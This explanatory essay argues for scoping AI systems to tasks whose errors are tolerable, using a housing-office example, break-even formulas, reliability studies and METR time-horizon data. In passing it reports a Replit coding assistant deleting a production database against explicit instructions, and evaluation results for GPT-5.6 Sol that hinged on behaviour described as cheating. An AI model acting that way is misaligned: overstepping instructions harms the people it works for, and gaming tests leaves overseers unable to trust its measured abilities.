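# Task scoping as a reliability strategy for AI deployment

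## What task scoping is and why reliability calls for it

Task scoping means limiting an AI system to a stated set of tasks, chosen so that the errors it will make on them are acceptable. It is useful because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI products, do many tasks well but still fail at most of them occasionally. An organisation that scopes such a system expects some errors and decides in advance where it will accept them.

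A city housing office that receives a thousand letters a week could have a language model sort them, sending each one to the repairs team, the rent team or the applications desk. It could have the model draft replies, which an officer reads, corrects and signs. Or it could let the model decide who is eligible for housing, based on the household's papers and the city's rules. Suppose one model could do all three jobs and was right 97% of the time at each.

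A model that missorts 3% of a thousand letters a week sends thirty to the wrong desk. Somebody there notices the mistake and forwards each one, and the sender waits an extra day. If the model decides a thousand housing applications with the same error rate, it gets thirty wrong, and some households lose a home they were entitled to. Probably nobody in the office will notice, because a wrongful refusal looks just like a rightful one. The same model is therefore reliable enough to sort letters but not to decide applications.

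A few engineering terms help describe what differs. The *failure rate* is the share of cases in which the system gets the answer wrong, here 3% throughout. *Severity* is the harm that one failure does, such as a day's delay or a lost home. *Verification* means having a person or a program check an answer before anyone relies on it. The effort this takes varies as much as severity does. Whoever opens a misdirected letter checks it in passing, with almost no extra effort. An officer needs a few minutes to check a draft reply. To check an eligibility decision properly, the officer has to go back to the papers and work through the rules, which is most of the labour of making the decision.

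Whether 97% is a fair guess for eligibility depends on the rules and on when the model is tested. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave frontier models 43 cases under the English-language requirement for UK immigration, and the models got every one right, though the true failure rate could still be about 8%. They then wrote a fictional statute on certifying spacecraft with nested exceptions, in which a condition applies unless B holds, unless C overrides B. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 such cases correctly. The researchers ran the seven failures ten more times each, and the model got all 70 attempts wrong. Every error in those first tests refused a case that qualified. A prompt that warned against the mistake cut the wrongful refusals from seven to four but added twenty wrongful approvals.

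By April the error rate on the same statute had dropped from about 10% to 1.5%, though the model's name had not changed. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that offers a rule engine as the alternative, so their choice of hard cases deserves some suspicion. But the improvement is easy to believe, because a vendor has little to gain from reporting that its rival's worst failure has mostly vanished. It is also the more troubling finding for a housing office, because an accuracy figure measured in March did not describe the product the office would have been using in April, and the next change could be for the worse.

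Many housing offices must also rank eligible households by need, and no statute determines the correct order. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this task in *Street-Level AI*, using questionnaires from real households seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis. They had a model compare households two at a time, built a full ranking from the comparisons, and then repeated the process with the same model and data. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, depending on the model and the group of households. Agreement with the city's official vulnerability scores was close to zero. To keep the data private, the researchers used small models from 2024 that could run on their own machines, so the results don't show how current systems would perform. Any office can still use the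 same test by ranking its files twice and comparing the results.

### Other routes to dependable results

Scoping is only one way to make AI dependable. The office could have an officer review everything the model produces. This works as long as the officer actually checks each output, but for eligibility decisions it uses up nearly all the time the model was supposed to save. The office could also add automatic checks, or take the decision away from the model, as Simpson and colleagues do. In their approach, a language model turns the written rules into code once, experts test the code, and a conventional program applies it to each case, so the same facts always give the same result. This requires rules that someone can write as code, so it wouldn't work for judging which of several families is at greater risk.

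Scoping limits which tasks the office gives the model, without changing the model itself. The model handles the letters, while officers still decide eligibility. Lower-stakes tasks tolerate more error, so they require a lower success rate. The drawback is that staff must still do everything outside the model's scope manually, including the many cases it would have got right.

Companies that run AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks with several steps, already work much like this. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. Reliability was the builders' biggest difficulty. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and the paper describes organisations deliberately giving up capability to keep control. Teams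 said they deployed to their own employees first because mistakes did less harm there and supervision was more readily available. Systems used by outsiders typically assisted an expert who made the final decision about the output. The percentages are rough, since the sample relies on the authors' professional networks and dates from 2025, but the teams' reasons are likely to hold for longer.

The remaining remedy is to wait for a better model. One of the interviewed teams had found this harder than it sounds because its prompts and tests were fitted so closely to the old model's behavior that a new model could break them, and it kept old models running alongside new ones. Engineers can fix that problem. The larger doubt is whether models become more reliable as quickly as they become more capable.

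### Reliability and capability

A system's capability is the best it can do, while its reliability is how consistently it does what its users require under the conditions of use. A brilliant surgeon who sometimes misses operations is highly capable but unreliable. AI developers usually publish only the average success rate on a set of test tasks, which mainly reflects capability.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew their account of reliability from fields that have worked on it for decades, including aviation, nuclear power and car-making. They found the same four concerns in each field.

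- **Consistency** is getting the same result from the same input. In 2024 ten journalists put one question to New York City's chatbot for businesses and received different answers, all incorrect.
- **Robustness** is holding up when conditions shift. A database times out, or a tenant writes "boiler's dead" where the test letters had "I wish to report a heating fault".
- **Predictability** is confidence that tracks correctness, so that the office knows which answers to check.
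- **Safety**, in the narrow sense used here, covers how often a system oversteps its limits and how much damage it does when that happens. In July 2025 a coding assistant made by the company Replit deleted an entire production database against explicit instructions.

Safety depends on how severe failures are as well as how often they happen. Rabanser and colleagues point out that engineers assess the two separately, because a component with rare but disastrous failures may be worse than one with frequent but harmless failures.

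They turned the four dimensions into twelve metrics and applied them to 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The team used 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Every agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked each agent how sure it was of its work. The overall reliability score, between 0 and 1, is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team left safety out of the score because averaging would hide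 rare disasters.

One of the metrics deserves a closer look, both because it shows what such a score leaves out and because the team had to correct it. *Outcome consistency* asks whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for the task is

$$(2p - 1)^2.$$

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. But the score is also 1 if the agent fails all five, so the spacecraft cases that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong 70 times out of 70 would score 1. Consistency is therefore useful only if the agent is also accurate, or at least if someone already knows where it fails. The consistency figures in the first version of the paper were too low because its formula gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability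 Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, has the revised results and an explanation of the correction.

The main finding still holds. In the original study, accuracy climbed steadily over 18 months of model releases, while reliability improved a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The tracker now covers 24 months and 15 agents. Average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

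Comparisons between successive models are more informative. The Gemini figures below come from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. The GPT figures come from Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and its page on *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Older and newer model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 |
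| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.81 → 0.89 |

Accuracy is a percentage and reliability is an index, so comparing their raw gains exaggerates how far reliability lags. A fairer comparison is how much of the distance to a perfect score each newer model covered. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro made half as many errors as its predecessor but closed only about a fifth of the reliability gap. On τ-bench, the two measures improved at more similar rates. GPT-5.5 removed just under half of the errors and about two fifths of the reliability gap. Reliability therefore lags clearly in open-ended work but only slightly in a structured job with set procedures. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structure itself may make consistent behaviour easier, though they acknowledge that other differences between the benchmarks could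 explain the result. If they are right, narrowing a task makes the system behave more consistently as well as limiting the damage it can do. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern, with a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench's airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

A more capable agent is not necessarily more reliable. In the table on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent that answers 25.7% of the questions correctly has a reliability of 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answers 76.2% correctly. The reliability score alone is therefore a poor basis for buying an agent. The tracker's newest entries are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. Developers have released stronger systems since, and it is unclear whether the lag has persisted in those.

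Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that is never wrong would also be consistent and predictable. Such a system would not need task scoping to be reliable. In *New Paper*, their essay on the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They concede that a straight line through their own data reaches perfect reliability in about three years. They distrust that projection because, in their judgement, going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. An office that has to decide this year whether to automate its refusals can hardly plan around either forecast.

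Scoping also depends on whether a model's errors are predictable. Imagine two models that each misplace a tenth of the housing office's letters. One always fails on handwritten letters, so the office can give those to a clerk and trust the model with the rest. The other misplaces a different tenth every day, so the office can't exclude its errors by narrowing the task. Rabanser and colleagues use this contrast to show that models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their errors are, and their data place current agents close to the second kind. Asking the model which answers it doubts is of limited help. One measure tests whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, with 0.5 equivalent to chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench, with an accuracy of around 80% on both.

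An office in that position should look for work in which failures do little harm or someone can easily catch them, because it is more likely to find that than work in which the model never fails. Sorting letters meets both conditions. Drafting is suitable as long as the officer still reads the drafts. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. For eligibility decisions that nobody reviews, the office would need a model whose errors it could either predict or almost rule out.

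## When an approximate or ambiguous answer is good enough

A task can tolerate mistakes for several reasons, and the reason determines which mistakes it can tolerate. A near answer may be as useful as the exact one, several answers may be acceptable, competent people may disagree about the answer, or a plainly wrong answer may be easy to notice and undo. People tend to lump these together as "low stakes" or "subjective", which hides that a task can meet one of these conditions and fall far short of another.

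### Four reasons to tolerate error

A task tolerates *near answers* if there is a true value and a known margin around it within which every answer serves the purpose equally well. If *v* is the true value and *m* the margin, an answer *a* is good enough whenever

$$|a - v| \le m.$$

A housing office that uses a forecast of next month's mail to plan its staffing loses nothing if the forecast predicts 4,100 letters and 4,300 arrive.

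A tolerance for small errors doesn't make a language model suitable for calculating drug doses, because nothing guarantees that the model's errors will be small. Suppose a child's weight implies a dose of 148 mg and the nurse gives 150 mg, because that is what the syringe can measure. The difference of about 1.4% is harmless for most drugs, though some, such as the heart drug digoxin, leave much less room for error. But if a model calculates the dose and misplaces the decimal point, the answer is 1,480 mg. For this kind of task, the spread of the errors matters as well as their frequency. A forecast that is always 4% off is good enough for staffing, but a dosing tool that is exactly right 999 times and gives ten times the correct dose once is unacceptable, and an ordinary calculator rounds correctly every time.

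A task has *several acceptable answers* if more than one answer would serve and competent people broadly agree on which ones. Ten librarians asked for ten books on the history of public housing will produce ten different lists, and a teacher would accept most of them. The choice of books can vary, but every book must exist, and language models sometimes invent titles. A reader with a library catalogue can catch an invented title in a minute. Omissions are harder to catch, because a list that leaves out the standard work on the subject looks just as complete as one that includes it, and the student who needs a reading list is least able to notice what is missing.

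*Disagreement* is a reason to tolerate an approximate or ambiguous answer when competent people with the same facts and enough time still reach different answers, and no accepted procedure can settle who is right. Two radiologists may disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, but a biopsy can settle it. Their disagreement means the question is hard, but it still has a right answer, and a model that guesses at random will be wrong about half the patients if half of them have tumours.

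Ranking job applicants involves something closer to real disagreement. Experienced recruiters would order the middle of a long list differently, and no later test will establish who was truly the fourth best. Where experts disagree like this, any answer that a competent person could defend with reasons is acceptable. But recruiters who disagree about fourth and fifth place would agree that the order must not depend on an applicant's surname, or on which file the model read first. The language models that Pokharel and colleagues tested on homeless households often produced quite different rankings from the same files. That variation is arbitrary and has little to do with a considered difference of opinion.

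Hiring also shows how easily people underestimate the harm from errors. The United Nations University opinion piece *AI is Not a High-Precision Technology* contrasts nuclear engineering, where a misstep could be a disaster, with hiring, where misclassifying an applicant might lead to a bad hire. An employer can see a bad hire, but it won't find out that it rejected someone who would have been excellent if that person ranked too low to be interviewed. Such a rejection mostly harms the applicant.

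The remaining reason to tolerate errors is that someone will notice them before they do much harm, and fixing them takes little work compared with what the system saves. This is the only reason the housing office can tolerate errors in sorting its letters, since each letter has one correct desk, with no acceptable near miss and no ambiguity. Errors must be both noticed in time and easy to fix. If the office sends a tenant's new address to a violent former partner, it may notice within the hour and still be unable to undo the mistake. A wrongful refusal of housing can often be reversed, but only if someone notices it.

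A summary of a case file for a judge is a harder test. Many different summaries of the same 300 pages would be acceptable, so an approximate answer seems good enough. But the judge reads the summary instead of the file, and so can't see what it leaves out. If the court first sends the summary to the lawyers on both sides, errors become fairly easy to catch, because the lawyers know the file and each has a reason to object to anything that hurts their client. If one side has no lawyer, half of that protection is lost. An organisation can therefore make errors easier or harder to correct by changing the arrangements around a task, without changing the model.

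### Narayanan's two conditions

Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers behind the reliability study, offers a shorter test in a post on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025). Narayanan says AI is useful at work despite its errors if checking the output takes less time than doing the work, or if errors don't matter, such as when someone uses a model to suggest or criticise ideas.

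For the first condition, his example is a search for a product that meets a set of specifications. Finding one may take an hour of browsing, while checking a given product against its data sheet takes a minute. The example works because the request is for *a* product that fits. If the buyer wants the *cheapest* one, the data sheet isn't enough, and a proper check means repeating the search. A small change in the request can therefore remove the whole advantage of checking over searching. Similarly, an officer at the housing office can quickly confirm that a draft reply gives the right appointment date, but needs much longer to confirm that it mentions every scheme the tenant could apply for.

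The speed of checking counts only if the check catches the errors that matter. An officer who glances at each draft for ten seconds is faster than one who writes it, but may miss those errors, so the condition can appear to be met when it isn't.

Not every open-ended task meets the condition that errors don't matter. The applicant ranking is open-ended, but its errors matter a great deal. Brainstorming does meet the condition, because a person discards the bad suggestions and loses only the time spent reading them.

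Individuals can also apply task scoping to their own daily work. Narayanan recommends that people identify particular uses of AI tools, with known benefits and risks, and repeat them, because those who turn to a tool whenever they feel like it are unlikely to think through the risks.

### A precedent in approximate computing

The reading list, the draft reply and the judge's summary all mix parts that tolerate error with parts that don't. Computer engineers face a similar problem in *approximate computing*, which means accepting hardware errors where the software can absorb them, in exchange for speed or energy savings. Chips use a good deal of energy to make sure every bit is correct. Running a chip at a lower voltage or refreshing its memory less often saves power but occasionally makes a bit wrong. An error in the colour of one pixel may go unnoticed, but an error in the part of an image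 file that describes its format can make the whole picture unreadable.

The difficulty is to stop the errors from spreading. In 2011 Sampson, Dietl and colleagues, in *EnerJ*, presented an extension of the programming language Java that does this. The programmer labels data as approximate or precise, and anything without a label counts as precise. Precise data carries the usual guarantees, while approximate data carries none at all, although the programmer can expect it to be mostly right. Before the program runs, a checker enforces these rules:

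- Precise data may flow into approximate data, but not the other way round. If `shade` is approximate and `total` is precise, the checker accepts `shade = total` and rejects `total = shade`.
- An approximate value may not decide what the program does next. Otherwise a program could test whether `shade` is 5 and set a precise flag to "yes" or "no" accordingly. It would never copy `shade` into the flag, but the flag would still depend on it.
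- An approximate number may not serve as a position in a list, because a wrong position could send the program looking beyond the list's end.

A program that obeyed these rules completely would be of little use, since it must eventually store or show its results. Sampson and colleagues noticed that many programs have a long phase that tolerates faults, followed by a phase that does not. One of their examples manipulates an image and then computes its checksum, which must be exact. The language therefore allows exceptions through what they call *endorsement*. The programmer writes `total = endorse(shade)` to certify that using the approximate value here will do no harm.

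An endorsement is a person's promise about a value and does not test it. The researchers proved that approximate data cannot affect precise results in a core version of the language without endorsements. Each endorsement is a deliberate exception to that guarantee, and a colleague reviewing the program can find them all by searching for a single word.

They tested the language on nine existing Java programs, in a simulation of hardware that did not yet exist, and estimated potential energy savings of 10% to 50% with little loss of accuracy. They call the estimates optimistic because their model leaves out the overhead of running and switching to the approximate hardware. Their hardware figures also suggest that tolerating even a low error rate brings most of the benefit. Arithmetic units that make an error about once in 10,000 operations save 22% of the energy per operation. Allowing a hundred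 times as many errors raises the saving only to 30%.

The number of endorsements varied widely. One small scientific program needed none. A 3D game engine had 63, or roughly one for every six lines declaring approximate data, and a barcode reader had 247, about one for every two. A barcode reader's output is either right or wrong, and the researchers scored it that way, whereas they scored the image programs by how far off the average pixel was. The comparison is only suggestive, because the programs differ in many other ways. But it fits the intuition that a task whose intermediate steps tolerate error but whose result must be exact needs many endorsements, where someone vouches for the approximate data. Programmers don't have to make every choice about approximation by hand. Misailovic, Carbin and colleagues at MIT developed a technique that automatically selects which arithmetic operations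 in a program can run on unreliable components.

An office could apply the same discipline to a language model. The model's guess about a letter's topic is approximate data, and using it to route the letter to a desk is harmless. But if the guess "this is not an appeal" also means that no one starts tracking a legal deadline, approximate data is determining what happens next, and someone should either knowingly endorse that use or forbid it.

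The analogy weakens when we try to measure quality. Sampson and colleagues could measure how much accuracy a program lost because they could also run it precisely and compare the two outputs. Approximate answers allow this comparison, at least in principle, but a reading list or a ranking of applicants has no precise version to compare against.

### Ambiguity makes bad answers harder to detect

When many answers are acceptable, an output has a lower standard to meet but takes more work to check. If a question has only one answer, a checker can often compare the output with a reference, or have a program do it. If it has many, an output can differ from the reference and still be acceptable, so the checker has to judge it on its merits. That takes much of the skill, and sometimes most of the time, needed to do the task itself.

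Disagreement makes this worse, because a reviewer's objection becomes weaker evidence that an answer is bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of a model's answers are bad. For a task with a clear answer, a reviewer might reject 99% of the bad answers and none of the good ones. For a contested task, the reviewer might reject only 60% of the bad answers, and also 20% of the good ones as a matter of taste. Out of a thousand answers, the reviewer then rejects 60 bad ones and 180 good ones, and lets 40 bad ones through. Three in four rejections are mistaken, so whoever built the system has some excuse for dismissing them as differences of opinion. With three independent reviewers and a majority vote, mistaken rejections fall to about 94, but about 35 bad answers still pass, and reviewing takes three times the labour. Adding reviewers therefore removes much of the noise, but the check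 remains weak.

For some work, a flaw that competent reviewers can't see doesn't matter. If nobody can tell which of two party invitations is better, either can go out. In other work, the flaw has effects later, where the reviewer isn't looking. A misleading summary, for example, can read well and lead to an unjust ruling. So an organisation that tolerates flawed answers because reviewers can't tell good ones from bad should ask what the answer is for, and whether a bad one would have effects that nobody would trace back to it.

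Models may also be weaker at this kind of work because of how developers train them. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a success. This is easiest when a program can recognise success automatically, as it can for much of mathematics and coding. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes the gains from this method during 2025 as particularly large in fields where answers are easy to verify. The leading score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to about 25% that year.

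Most published benchmarks also consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee contrasts these with real workplaces, where people may not agree afterwards on whether someone did a job well, and adds that employers struggle to judge human workers in such cases too. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this a selection bias, in which the need for mechanical scoring pushes benchmarks towards tasks with clear answers. Clear answers also let people find faults in the test itself and calculate an error rate, which nobody could calculate for a test of good judgment. Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a once-popular test of general knowledge, contain errors, so the highest score a model could legitimately earn is around 93%.

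Automatic tests can miss problems that would lead maintainers to reject code. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, looked at code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. All of the changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but according to the March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of them. Deciding whether code belongs in a project is partly a matter of judgment, so passing a precise test is rather weak evidence that maintainers would accept it. METR warns against reading benchmark scores naively, and allows that agents might do better with more human feedback or better prompting.

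METR's best-known work estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete, and it too began with tasks that a program could score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's caveat that automatically scored tasks tend to be less open-ended and to need fewer value judgments. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which required the kind of judgment that AI research needs.

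In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than "useful", since METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful.

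| Task in METR's update | Who or what produced the answers | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a new AI evaluation | AI models | Scores from METR researchers | 0 designs considered useful |
| Score philosophical arguments | AI models | Human performance | Models fell short |

Newsroom America gives neither the number of designs nor the size of the gap in philosophy, and zero useful designs out of five would be much weaker evidence than zero out of two hundred. METR's staff may also be demanding judges of work in their own speciality. Still, other tests on real work had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In the same week as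 METR, OpenAI reported that its models do less well on tasks its employees give them than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original collection. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret that difference.

The evaluation task is the most relevant to scoping. There are many good ways to design an evaluation, so someone looking for work that tolerates approximate answers might well have chosen it. METR could tell that the designs fell short because its researchers design evaluations for a living. An organisation without such people might have used them. The philosophy task suggests that it could not safely have relied on a second model to check the work either, at least for arguments of that kind. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks that are hard to verify will remain difficult to establish, so a buyer shouldn't count on a published score to replace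 expert checking.

Easy correction is the strongest of the four reasons to accept an approximate or ambiguous answer, because it allows for the answer being wrong, as long as someone notices the error. Closeness to the right answer is almost as strong a reason when even the system's largest errors fall within the acceptable margin. The other two reasons, several acceptable answers and disagreement, are weaker on their own because they widen the range of answers that count as right without providing a way to detect a wrong one.

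An organisation can often get better results by separating the exact parts of an ambiguous task from the rest, much as an EnerJ programmer does. In the housing office's draft replies, many tones and paragraph orders are acceptable, but the rent owed, the appointment date and the appeal deadline each have only one correct value. A conventional program can fill in those values from the office's records, and the officer can use the time saved to check what no program can look up, such as whether the letter answers the tenant's question.

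## How tolerance lowers the success rate and the testing required

A housing office can decide whether a model is good enough by comparing its accuracy with the *required success rate*, the lowest share of correct answers at which using the model is better than not using it. To make a first estimate of this rate, the office only needs to know how much it gains from a correct answer and how much it loses from a wrong one.

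### The break-even rate

Call the gain *B* and the loss *C*, and measure both in minutes of staff time. If the model is right with probability *p*, the office gains on average *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* per case. Using the model pays as long as that figure isn't negative, which means

$$p \ge \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

Say a clerk needs two minutes to read a letter and choose its desk, so each correctly sorted letter saves two minutes. A missorted letter takes six minutes to fix, because somebody has to open it, work out where it belongs and send it on. Sorting then needs a success rate of 6/8, or 75%, to break even.

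A correct eligibility decision might save an officer 20 minutes. If the harm from a wrong one is equivalent to losing 2,400 minutes, a full working week, counting the appeal, the second hearing and a stay in emergency accommodation, the required success rate is 2,400/2,420, or about 99.2%.

A model that is right 97% of the time at both jobs is well above the first figure but below the second. It saves the office about 29 hours over a thousand letters but loses about 877 hours over a thousand applications, which is more than twice the time the officers would have spent deciding every case themselves.

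The required success rate depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*. If an error costs as much as a correct answer saves, a model that is right half the time breaks even. When an error costs much more than that, the office can tolerate a failure rate of roughly *B*/*C*, so a tenfold rise in the cost of an error adds about one nine to the required success rate, for example from 99% to 99.9%.

*C* is therefore the figure to scrutinize. A week of staff time covers only the office's loss from a wrongful refusal, and the family that loses a home would set *C* higher. If *C* is ten times larger, the required rate is 99.92%. Anyone can lower the requirement by leaving someone's losses out of *C*, so the office should record whose losses it has counted.

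*C* also averages over different kinds of error. In Simpson and colleagues' spacecraft tests, the warning prompt led to three fewer wrongful refusals but twenty more wrongful approvals. It would still have been an improvement if a wrongful refusal did at least seven times as much harm as a wrongful approval.

The formula flatters the officers, too, because it assumes they never make mistakes. If they get a share *e* of cases wrong, at the same cost per error, the model only has to beat that:

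$$p \ge \frac{(1 - e)\,C}{B + C}.$$

If officers wrongly decide 2% of applications, the required success rate for eligibility drops from 99.2% to 97.2%, which the 97% model almost meets. This is a fair argument for automation, but an office can use it only if it has measured its own officers' errors.

### What a check changes

Now suppose an officer checks each of the model's decisions. The check takes *k* minutes and catches a share *d* of the errors. When the officer catches one, they decide the case by hand, so the office gains nothing on that case and loses only the time spent checking. The condition becomes

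$$p \ge \frac{(1 - d)\,C + k}{B + (1 - d)\,C}.$$

A five-minute check that catches 90% of errors lowers the required success rate for eligibility from 99.2% to about 94%. With the check, the model with a 97% success rate saves about seven minutes per case, and three wrong decisions in a thousand get through instead of thirty.

Those are generous assumptions. If the check takes ten minutes, the required rate rises to 96%. If it still takes five minutes but catches only half the errors, as could happen when an officer starts to skim, the required rate is 98.8% and the 97% model is again not good enough.

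Narayanan's condition that checking must take less time than doing the work also follows from the formula. When *k* equals *B*, the required success rate is 100%, and when *k* exceeds *B*, no model is good enough.

Some checks take more time than they save. If 97% of letters were sorted correctly, a clerk who spent 30 seconds checking each one and caught 90% of the mistakes would save only about 10 seconds of rework per letter. The office should skip the check and fix mistakes as they turn up.

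### Steps that depend on each other

An agent that handles an application might open the file, read the payslips, look up the income limit, compare the two, and so on. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *q* and every one has to succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$p = q^n.$$

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a twenty-step task succeeds 82% of the time. That is enough for a job like sorting but far too low for deciding eligibility, where each of the twenty steps would have to succeed 99.96% of the time. A ten-step task with the same 99% rate per step succeeds 90% of the time, which helps explain why most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes.

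The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task. If the model fails mostly on the same few messy files, its failures overlap and the overall success rate is higher than the formula gives. It is also higher if the agent notices and fixes its own mistakes.

Errors don't compound in this way across a long list of separate jobs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, explains that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Sorting a thousand letters is a two-minute task done a thousand times, and a mistake on one letter doesn't affect the other 999. So an office can give a model a large amount of work without demanding more of it, as long as the pieces don't depend on each other.

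### Time horizons

METR's measurements show how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, usually by paying skilled people to attempt them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the *80% time horizon* is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons express a task's difficulty in human time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

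The gap between the two horizons can be very large. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Lee gives METR's 50% figure as 12 hours. (METR first estimated 14.5 hours, but corrected a statistical mistake in March.) The 80% figure that circulates with it is 70 minutes, close to METR's first estimate of 63 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the length of the manageable task to about a tenth.

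Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had longer time horizons at both success rates. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts its 50% horizon at about 16 hours, and Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | a little over 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | about 4 hours |

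The longer figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns that anything above 16 hours is unreliable on these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged collection would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. METR (2026) names the choice of tasks as the most important source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but barely changed how fast horizons double.

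What counts as a success can also be disputed. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored certain behaviour by the model, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as cheating. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the attempts involving this behaviour as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A buyer who compares a published success rate with a required one should find out what the testers counted as a success.

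The success rate an AI needs depends on the job. A 50% rate is enough where an error does no more harm than a success does good, and METR's 80% horizon is a reasonable guide for work like sorting, which needs 75%. Marcus objects that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. That is too strong for these jobs, but it holds for work like deciding eligibility, because METR publishes no horizon near 99%.

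### Averages over different tasks

METR says that an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours falls somewhere between having an even chance at every two-hour task and always succeeding at half of them while always failing the rest. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

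If an organisation could tell these groups apart in advance, it could give GPT-5 only the tasks the model always completes. The system would then be reliable, even though GPT-5's average success rate across all the groups is about half.

The kind of work can be a better guide than its length to which tasks agents can handle alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. If errors in all three jobs cost three times what a success saves, as in letter sorting, OpenAI could leave the monitoring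 to agents but would lose by leaving them the other two.

Real work also seems to be harder than METR's tasks. Naam uses internal data to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for unclear or impossible requests. He puts the gap between these horizons and what forecasters infer from benchmark scores at more than thirtyfold. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It compares its agents with people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company.

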